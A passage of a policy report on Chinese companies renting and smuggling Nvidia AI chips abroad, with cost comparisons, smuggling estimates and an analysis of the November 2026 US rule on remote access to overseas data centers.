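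Ontiveros and colleagues write that contracts with specialist AI cloud companies usually last two to three years, with five at the upper end. Tan writes that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

### Who rents what

ByteDance has the largest single deal with a published chip count. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that ByteDance plans to use about 500 Blackwell systems, or roughly 36,000 B200 chips, in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* puts the likely cost of the hardware above $2.5 billion. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani stressed that its customers do not own the chips, and Nvidia said the export rules allow such clouds "by design".

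ByteDance also rents chips in Europe. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, found that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, had a contract at a Norwegian data center run by the British company Nscale. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance.

Alibaba's renting is harder to measure. Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, a computing company with subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, and found about $13.3 billion in deals for 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The $13.3 billion total overstates the renting because it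 combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, including about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed subsidiaries.

| Renter | Place | Chips | Reported value | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell | About $100 million of hardware | AI for finance and health |
| Tencent (not confirmed) | Japan and Australia | 15,000 B200 and B300 | About $1.2 billion in rent over three years, later raised | Not known |
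| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | Over $2.5 billion of hardware | Research outside China; serving global customers |
| ByteDance | Norway | Over 2,000 B200 | Not known | Not known |
| Tencent | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | Part of about $3 billion in Nscale deals | Not known |

The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), which describes the Tencent lease as planned. The five rows total about 61,000 chips, but many were not yet running when the deals became public. The table also leaves out ByteDance's business with Oracle, which may be larger than everything in it.

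After Nvidia presented its next-generation Rubin chips in January 2026, Chinese companies began talks about renting them in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (2026). The article adds that such deals usually leave Chinese developers with fewer chips and more inconvenience than their American competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists inconveniences such as limited allocations, slow connections across borders, little freedom to customize the system and sometimes a queue.

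In summer 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, BIS's enforcement arm began to list the countries where Chinese firms were using Nvidia chips remotely (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The renting was still legal, even though an enforcement office was reviewing it.

### Did the controls cause the renting?

The order of events loosely fits the claim that Chinese firms came to rent the chips they could not buy. After the controls of October 2022, the firms that reporters found renting were mostly using chips inside China. The United States tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. A month later Alibaba dropped its plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed the export controls, according to Fortune (2024). The reports about American cloud companies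 followed in 2024. Reuters had searched only about a year of tenders, so there is no earlier period to compare them with to confirm that this was a delayed response, as the timing suggests.

The H20 restriction of April 2025 should be a better test, because it cut off the best chip that Chinese firms could still buy from Nvidia. The two people who spoke to the *Financial Times* said that training abroad had risen steadily since then. But Chinese firms were already renting a lot before the restriction. The engineers from Beijing had been using their Malaysian data center since the previous July, and ByteDance had been leasing H100s from Aolani since February. Around the turn of the year, ByteDance had also set aside $7 billion to rent Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, after reportedly buying more than 200,000 H20s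 over the previous year. So it was renting better chips elsewhere even while it could buy weaker ones to use at home.

Malaysia's chip imports show how easily timing can mislead about the effect of a rule. Huang and Lin report that the country imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. The spike coincided with the H20 restriction, but servers take time to order and ship, and buyers had a different rule in mind. The AI Diffusion Rule was about to cap chip purchases by countries like Malaysia, and one investor in a server-leasing fund said its manager had urged him to "move fast before the rules tighten up". In May, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the caps, which made offshore renting easier just as the H20 restriction made it more attractive. A growing number of Blackwell chips also reached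 data centers that year. Any of these changes could have increased renting by itself.

The pressure to rent eased a little in January 2026 when, according to The Decoder, China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s, a chip better than the H20, for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Renting abroad continued anyway, and news of ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia came out soon afterwards. The firms may have had other reasons to be abroad, or they may have wanted Blackwell chips, which they still could not buy.

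Chinese firms also had reasons unrelated to the chip controls for using data centers abroad. Alibaba's cloud has had data centers in Kuala Lumpur since October 2017, five years before the controls, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). Oracle's relationship with ByteDance also predates the controls. Efrati's *With TikTok Deal, Oracle Could Gain Billion-Dollar Cloud Customer* described plans for Oracle to house TikTok's data. Tencent's cloud business opened a new site in Osaka in 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *AI Infra Insights*, in the same area where Datasection planned its first cluster. About a quarter of ByteDance's revenue comes from outside China, and a company with hundreds of millions of foreign users needs servers near them regardless of US export controls.

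The two explanations imply different things about training. A company that serves users in Jakarta has good reason to run its models nearby, because distance slows every reply. Training doesn't need to happen near users, and a company with enough good chips at home would normally prefer to do it there. The engineers who carried their data to Malaysia and their model back to Beijing were plainly there to train a model, not to serve Malaysian users. The operator in Singapore who told the *Financial Times* that "you need the best chips" was also talking about training. At the same time, Chinese companies were increasingly using Chinese chips to answer users' requests at home and keeping Nvidia's for training.

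DeepSeek had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans. In late 2025, while its rivals were training abroad, people with knowledge of the company said that it was training in China. This is what one would expect if the rivals went abroad because they lacked chips. But DeepSeek is only one company, and The Information reported that it was also using smuggled Blackwell chips, so its old stock may not have been enough.

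So there is a fairly strong case that the controls caused much of the move abroad for training. The firms' overseas subsidiaries were also buying chips outright, and The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) quotes a former State Department official who thought they did so on a large scale. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Chinese companies hurried to rent more in November 2026, when they feared that Washington would restrict remote access. They would have had less reason to hurry if they had rented abroad only to be near their users.

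It is unclear how much of this overseas renting the controls caused, because the public record rarely separates training from serving users, and the same chips can do both. Moonshot approached European data centers in autumn 2026 mainly to run models, with training as a second interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. ByteDance says its Malaysian cluster is for both research and global customers, but has not published the split. If three-quarters of the cluster's 36,000 chips serve foreign users who would have needed them anyway, the controls moved 9,000 chips' worth of activity to Malaysia, and if only a quarter do, they moved 27,000 chips' worth.

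## Do firms turn to owning chips when renting is checked?

Chinese firms rented chips because they could not buy them, but a rule on renting could lead customers to buy instead. If cloud companies had to identify their customers and report large training runs, customers who want privacy or are barred from renting could run their own hardware.

The United States proposed a rule to check renting in January 2024 and apparently never finalized it, so claims about how customers would respond to it are forecasts. Since then, restricted buyers have obtained many chips of their own through foreign subsidiaries and smuggling. But most of the known purchases were made while renting was still legal, so they are weak evidence of what a check on renting would do.

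### The 2024 proposal

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was mainly a response to hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could catch up. A presidential order of January 2021 had required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks. A second order, in October 2023, extended the mandate to AI training, out of concern that foreign hackers could train large models on rented chips.

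Each American cloud provider would have had to:

- collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses;
- verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it;
- keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last in use;
- make its foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop any that failed to;
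- tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later. Commerce would also have gained the power to ban or restrict accounts for foreign persons or whole countries with a record of using American clouds for attacks. Providers with a good program for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

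Several groups warned that customers would leave. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, predicted that the checks would drive people who value their privacy to foreign providers. It thought business customers would have an especially strong incentive to switch, since they would have to disclose their owners. ITIF, a technology think tank, made the same prediction about law-abiding foreign customers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). CCIA (2024) and ten other trade associations told Commerce that the rule might discourage customers from using American services.

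The Consumer Choice Center's *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) makes the boldest forecast, that most Americans would give up domestic services entirely. This seems exaggerated, because providers would have had to verify only foreign customers. But ITIF pointed out that providers can't tell who is foreign without asking Americans for proof too.

These are predictions, and several come from groups whose members would have paid for the checks. In most of them, customers would rent from another provider. Some customers might even have stayed with the same American provider by renting from a foreign subsidiary, since BIS did not intend to cover those. Customers with something to hide would also still be renting, since ITIF expected them to use stolen identities, shell companies or verified accounts bought on the black market, or to keep their training runs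 just below the reporting threshold.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition mentioned ownership only to argue that the rule was pointless, since a cybercriminal can buy a cheap used computer and connect it to any open Wi-Fi network. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a forecast closer to AI training in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They imagine a system in which AI chips carry a built-in device that enforces rules, and they warn that some actors might stockpile chips without the device or build secret data centers. They expect small amounts of computing power to escape such a system, though probably not enough to stop it from governing the most powerful models.

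No customer ever had to choose between passing these checks and buying chips. The consultation on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024, the latest event in the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

### Renting and owning compared

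The cost of an identity check would probably not persuade a large customer to buy chips. BIS estimated that a check would take a provider 20 minutes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought this far too low and cited a survey of banks that spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Renting an eight-chip server costs roughly $238,000 a year at the rate for Datasection's Sydney site, which is about $29,700 a year per chip. A $4,500 review would add about 2 percent to the first year's bill. A customer like Shenzhen University, which spent about $28,000 on its cloud account, would pay 16 percent more if the provider passed on the whole cost, but it would struggle to afford a comparable server.

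The same Datasection contracts give a rough idea of when buying is cheaper. Datasection paid about $64,000 per chip for servers with Nvidia's B300s. Its Sydney customer pays the annual rent plus a setup fee of about $7,400 per chip. If an owner spends *c* dollars a year on electricity, space and staff for each chip, buying is cheaper after *T* years when:

64,000 + *c* × *T* < 7,400 + 29,700 × *T*

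Buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 2.3 years if *c* is $5,000, and after about 2.9 years if *c* is $10,000. The calculation leaves out interest and the chips' resale value, and assumes the owner keeps the chips busy.

Smuggled chips resell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power. At those prices, and with running costs of $5,000 a year, a smuggled B300 would take between 3.6 and 4.9 years to become cheaper than a rented one. Anyone who smuggles chips when they could rent them probably has a reason other than saving money, such as secrecy, control or the ability to keep data in China.

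A firm that rents chips can start almost at once if the provider has a server available. A firm that owns them has to buy the chips and find a building with enough power and cooling, although it can rent the space. Large orders take time whether a firm rents or buys, as the delays at Datasection's sites show.

The smallest useful purchase depends on the task. The Southern University of Science and Technology rented one eight-chip server for four months. A buyer could also purchase a single server, but the newest systems come in larger units, and the 72-chip racks in INF Tech's Jakarta deal cost about $3.1 million each. Owning is therefore easiest for people whose work can run on an ordinary computer and for companies that can afford to fill a data center. Customers in between have the most trouble replacing a cloud account with their own chips.

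Chip owners are better protected than renters if the rules change later. When BIS tightened the rules on sales to Chinese companies abroad in May 2026, it let data centers keep running and servicing the chips they already had, according to the financial news site investingLive. The November 2026 rule on remote access is harder on renters. It gives data centers that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a license, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Owners may still have trouble with repairs and replacements, but they have time to look for other suppliers.

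| | Renting | Buying lawfully | Buying smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front cost per B300 | About $7,400 | About $64,000 | About $96,000 to $128,000 |
| Years of use before buying is cheaper | – | About 2.3 | About 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Delivery | At once if a server is free; months for a large cluster | Depends on chips, space and power | Depends on a broker; the shipment may fail |
| Smallest useful purchase | One server for a few months | One server, or a rack for about $3.1 million | A few chips |
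| Later cut-off | The provider can end the service | Installed chips keep running | Installed chips keep running, but repairs may be hard to get |

*The prices are estimates from the Datasection and INF Tech deals and Epoch AI's resale mark-ups. The break-even times assume running costs of $5,000 a year per chip.*

### Buying through subsidiaries abroad

For about a year, Chinese companies may have been able to buy the best American chips openly through subsidiaries outside China. The headquarters test had covered such subsidiaries since November 2023. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear whether subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia still needed a license. investingLive describes the gap as unintentional.

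BIS kept some restrictions. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risk, BIS warned at the same time that exporters might need a license if they knew their chips or cloud services would be used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial developers.

The Commerce Department also drafted a broader rule that could have closed the gap. It would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but the department withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official described the discussions as preliminary.

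On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance that companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips wherever they are located. The guidance covers Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350x.

Nobody has published a count of the chips that subsidiaries bought in the meantime. According to investingLive, one person in the chip industry told Reuters that hundreds of thousands may have been exported through the gap. That is only an estimate, but if subsidiaries bought 200,000 chips, that would be more than three times the roughly 61,000 in the largest reported rentals with a published chip count. The rental total leaves out ByteDance's business with Oracle.

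These purchases suggest that some Chinese firms prefer to own chips even when they can rent them freely. A subsidiary that puts its own chips in a Malaysian data center lets its parent in Beijing use them remotely, just as the parent could use rented chips, but without a cloud company in between. Short supply may also be part of the reason, since a firm that can't find enough chips to rent may buy some as well.

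Chinese companies could also own computing power inside the United States. The SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that it is not illegal for these companies to build data centers there and use them from abroad.

### Smuggled chips

Other restricted buyers have relied on diversion. In the largest prosecution, US prosecutors accuse employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed them on to China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors specifically allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. Prosecutors say the front company had no capacity to store or use so many servers.

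US officials also suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the large Alibaba deals, of passing Nvidia chips on to China, Stan reports. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but the gap doesn't prove it, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none did. If the suspicion is correct, renting and smuggling helped each other, because a cloud company has an ordinary reason to import chips in bulk.

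Smaller cases range from a college student with six A100s to an alleged diversion of about 10,000 H100s. A plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 chips reached China. In another case, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still includes it in its tally of diverted chips.

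Its full list comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the chips have the same combined computing power as that many Nvidia H100s. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, which no court has confirmed, account for 89 percent of that total.

### How many chips?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

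One method of estimating how many chips were smuggled into China starts from the known cases, discounts them for false allegations and failed shipments, and scales the result up for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and reporters have detected about a quarter of the total, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The estimate depends heavily on this rate. If 200,000 known chips reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 800,000 at 25 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. The method gives a median of about 530,000.

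The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that bypass the dealers. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. Earlier estimates don't add much independent support either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk projected that figure forward to 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also borrowed much of its dealer method from CNAS.

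| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk analyst | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Published December 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | – |

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 actual chips, rather than H100-equivalents, through 2025, with an upper limit of about 1.1 million. The two estimates may be compatible, because SemiAnalysis's could cover almost a year more.

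SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centers outside China. Much of the data is private, but Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending, mainly because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where it was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

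The gap includes ordinary servers, which need no license. To identify AI servers, the analysts divide the value of shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000. That is far too much for ordinary servers, but it fits the price of about $350,000 for eight Blackwell chips in the INF Tech deal. The method can't show whether a license covered the chips. Nvidia had licenses to sell H200s to about ten Chinese firms but had delivered none by the end of May 2026, according to investingLive, which makes it less likely that the early shipments were licensed.

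Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion buys 220,000 chips, which would need about a third of a gigawatt. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore come from earlier years or be based on data that outsiders can't check. Large-scale smuggling seems well established, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about five.

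### Did the buyers respond to cloud rules?

Almost all of this buying was a response to rules on chips, because renting was barely regulated. When the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that the rule's formal repeal would leave no US export control on renting out computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) later suggested that BIS had left foreign data centers alone because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

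Smuggling also rose and fell with the chip rules. According to Epoch AI, the *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the United States was restricting the H20. Demand on the gray market appeared to ease when Washington lifted the restriction. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in all of 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, three times its figure for 2024. Foreign data centers were renting to Chinese customers throughout, so a closed rental market can't explain the increase.

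The AI Diffusion Rule is a partial exception. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, it was meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centers as well as chip sales. Most companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, and some buyers in Southeast Asia hurried to get chips before then. But many of them were data center operators that planned to rent the chips out, so the threat of the rule increased the supply of rented computing power.

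Some customers may have bought chips because a cloud company refused them. Two small American providers turned Chinese customers away in 2024, and providers have to screen customers against sanctions lists. But no known smuggling case involves a buyer who turned to smuggling after being refused a rental. In the best-documented response to closer checks, the customer kept renting. The Malaysian data center that the engineers from Beijing used had asked their employer to rent through a different company.

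It is hard to predict how many renters would buy chips if they had to. A smuggling network that can move hundreds of thousands of chips could serve some of them. But many of the firms most eager to own chips have probably bought them already, and the remaining renters may be less willing to pay smugglers' prices or break the law. A company with large businesses abroad, such as ByteDance, also has more to lose from prosecution than a broker in Shenzhen.

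### What regulators lose when a customer buys

A cloud company knows who pays for an account and can close it. ChinaTalk argues that this lets regulators distinguish between customers. The Commerce Department banned all sales of the best chips to China partly because it could not tell who was using them there, whereas a cloud company can refuse a military laboratory and keep serving a hospital. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition similarly argued against the 2024 proposal that rented servers are less dangerous than a criminal's own computer because the provider can detect abuse and stop it.

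The coalition also signed the joint letter in which CCIA and the other associations told Commerce that cloud companies do not readily know how customers train AI. Both claims can be true, because a provider may notice that a server is attacking other computers without knowing what kind of model another customer is training. But a provider can flag a very large training run from its billing records alone.

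If a customer buys chips instead of renting them, regulators lose the billing records and the ability to have the service cut off. How much else they lose depends on where the chips are. A subsidiary that keeps its chips in a rented data hall in Malaysia still has a landlord, an electricity supplier and a government that can inspect the building. Chips smuggled into China are out of reach of American officials, who can only try to stop the next shipment. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's deliveries to the alleged front company long before the indictment became public, but it could not switch off the servers that had already arrived.

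## What did the November 2026 US rule on remote access change?

Since November 19, 2026, anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a foreign data center has needed a US license if they know the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers nearly all the large rentals that have become public, but not small rentals or data centers inside the United States.

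The rule was expected. At the end of August, Wang's *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (2026) said that Washington might extend its controls from chip shipments to remote use. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process. More surprisingly, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

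This is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, without waiting for public comments. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change the details.

### When a data center's customers matter

The main requirement is in section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a license if all of the following are true:

- It exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them.
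- It knows that a data center will use them to provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The amount provided to such companies is more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the legal measure of computing power.

The rule treats a company as Chinese if it meets the headquarters test that already applied to chip sales, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese wherever it rents computing power. In using the same test, the new control is, as BIS says, "a logical extension" of the existing ones.

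A supplier "knows" something under the rule if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. In INF Tech's Jakarta deal, the server maker Aivres had found the Chinese customer before the Indonesian operator bought anything. Aivres would clearly need a license for the same sale today. A supplier selling to a data center with no customers yet would have to judge who is likely to rent there.

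US export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers can't use this exemption for a foreign-made server containing the chips if they know the chips will serve a covered data center.

The rule also applies when a data center's customers change. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 2,000 chips for European customers and a year later leases them to ByteDance. The operator now needs a license even though no chip has moved, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer. It needs one even if it had no part in the original export. In 2009 BIS had reasoned that a cloud provider doesn't transfer anything controlled to its customer, but under the new rule, starting to serve a customer can require a license.

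BIS will review license applications case by case, so it could approve a large lease for a bank and refuse the same lease to an AI developer. How much the rule restricts renting will depend heavily on these decisions.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

A data center does not need a license under section 744.24 to provide computing power for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed or products for an online shopper. BIS's reason is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

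ByteDance, the largest known Chinese renter, probably has the most to gain from this, because TikTok depends on a recommendation system. ByteDance also develops language models, and the same chips can run either. An operator that leases 10,000 chips to ByteDance for TikTok's feed may not need a license, while one that leases it 1,000 chips to train a language model needs one.

The two may be hard to tell apart. Trade associations told the Commerce Department in 2024 that providers do not readily know what their customers train. An operator could ask the customer to promise to use the chips only for recommendations, or it could require some way of checking. If a promise were enough, customers could use the exemption to get around the rule fairly easily.

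### Five countries where any large operator may need a license

The rule separately requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add others.

Companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, get an exception, but it removes only the license requirement based on the destination country. Oracle's supplier can ship it chips in Malaysia without a license if Oracle will use them to serve a Malaysian bank, but needs a license if Oracle will use them for a large lease to ByteDance. The supplier has to report shipments made under the exception, and Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* that the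 reports are monthly.

| Data center's operator and location | Customer | License for new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes, because of the country |
| US company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, but the supplier must report |
| US company in Malaysia | ByteDance, 2,000 B200s for language models | Yes, because of the customer |
| British company in Norway | ByteDance, 2,000 B200s for language models | Yes, because of the customer |
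| British company in Norway | ByteDance, 300 B200s, with no other Chinese customers | No |
| US company in the United States | ByteDance, 2,000 B200s for language models | No |

*The table applies the two new requirements to invented examples.*

This arrangement gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia. A local operator has to wait for a license even if it has never had a Chinese customer, while an American competitor in the same market does not. Some of the region's ordinary cloud business may therefore move to American companies. This activity would stay within the compute layer, but more of the region's chips would be run by companies that the US government can regulate directly.

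BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from their countries, tighten chip licensing or blacklist the people and companies involved. These threats matter because American inspectors can't easily check who is using a server in Johor without Malaysia's help.

A third part of the rule makes it harder for companies from restricted countries to have their own advanced chips made in factories abroad. They could otherwise have used those chips instead of renting Nvidia's.

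### How many chips fit under the threshold?

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, but those figures assume the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, which the legal measure does not allow.

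BIS's instructions for license applications, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip. On that method, the threshold is:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips total about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. They are in 32 racks of 72 chips each, and only four racks together would fit under the threshold.

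| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern University of Science and Technology | 8 A100s | 40,000 | 0.003 |
| ByteDance in Norway | 2,000 B200s | 72 million | 6 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwells | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent in Osaka (customer not confirmed) | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

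*The calculations use a TPP of about 5,000 for an A100 and 36,000 for every Blackwell chip.*

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long. Chips with a combined TPP of 12 million can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. Training programs rarely use chips at full speed. If they reach 40 percent of it, or 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin, would take 193 days to train. One that takes 10²⁶ would need more than five years, compared with about 18 days on ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

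So a lease just under the threshold is useful for small models, experiments, adapting an existing model and serving a fair number of users, but it is much too slow for training frontier models. BIS says the rule is meant to prevent access to enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold seems better suited to preventing training than running models, since a company can divide its users' requests among many small leases.

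### One customer or all of them?

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. The law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to an entity, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies.

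Whether BIS counts customers separately or together makes a large difference. A data center might rent 200 B200s to each of ten Chinese start-ups. Each start-up would have 7.2 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they would have 72 million. If BIS counts them separately, the data center needs no license and could take on a hundred more such customers. If BIS counts them together, the data center can rent only about 333 B200s to all its Chinese customers without a license.

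Morrison Foerster's advice fits the combined count better. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A cautious operator would probably count all its Chinese customers together until BIS clarifies the point.

Splitting a lease between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that operate as a unified whole and share resources and workloads over a network. INF Tech could not avoid the threshold by spreading its 32 racks over eight of one operator's buildings if those buildings worked as a single system.

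### Routes that remain

A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected cloud companies in ten countries. None of the ten would cross the threshold, and none would know about the other nine unless the customer told it. The definition of linked data centers seems to depend on how the sites are connected, not on whether they share a customer. But the sites might become linked if the customer networked them to train one model.

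Such an arrangement would work reasonably well for answering users' requests, which a company can send to whichever site is free, and for running unrelated experiments. Training one large model across ten sites would be slower and harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. To match ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia this way, a company would need at least 109 sites, and managing a contract for each would be expensive even if all of them were lawful.

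The headquarters test works only if the supplier can find out who controls the customer. The rule covers indirect access, so renting through a middleman doesn't make a large lease lawful, but it may make the lease harder to detect.

A company could also move its headquarters out of China. If the new headquarters is genuine and the company has no Chinese parent, it may fall outside the test even if its founders and most of its engineers are Chinese. BIS would have to decide whether the headquarters was genuine.

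In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a separate rule that extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but it soon suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. The remote access rule does not depend on the blacklist, so it still covers the subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But a blacklisted company's affiliate could fall outside both sets of controls if it is outside China and has no Chinese parent at the top of its ownership chain.

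**Chips already installed.** Data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS says those that don't will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand or will need replacement chips, but less so for one that has all the chips it wants and a Chinese tenant with several years left on its lease.

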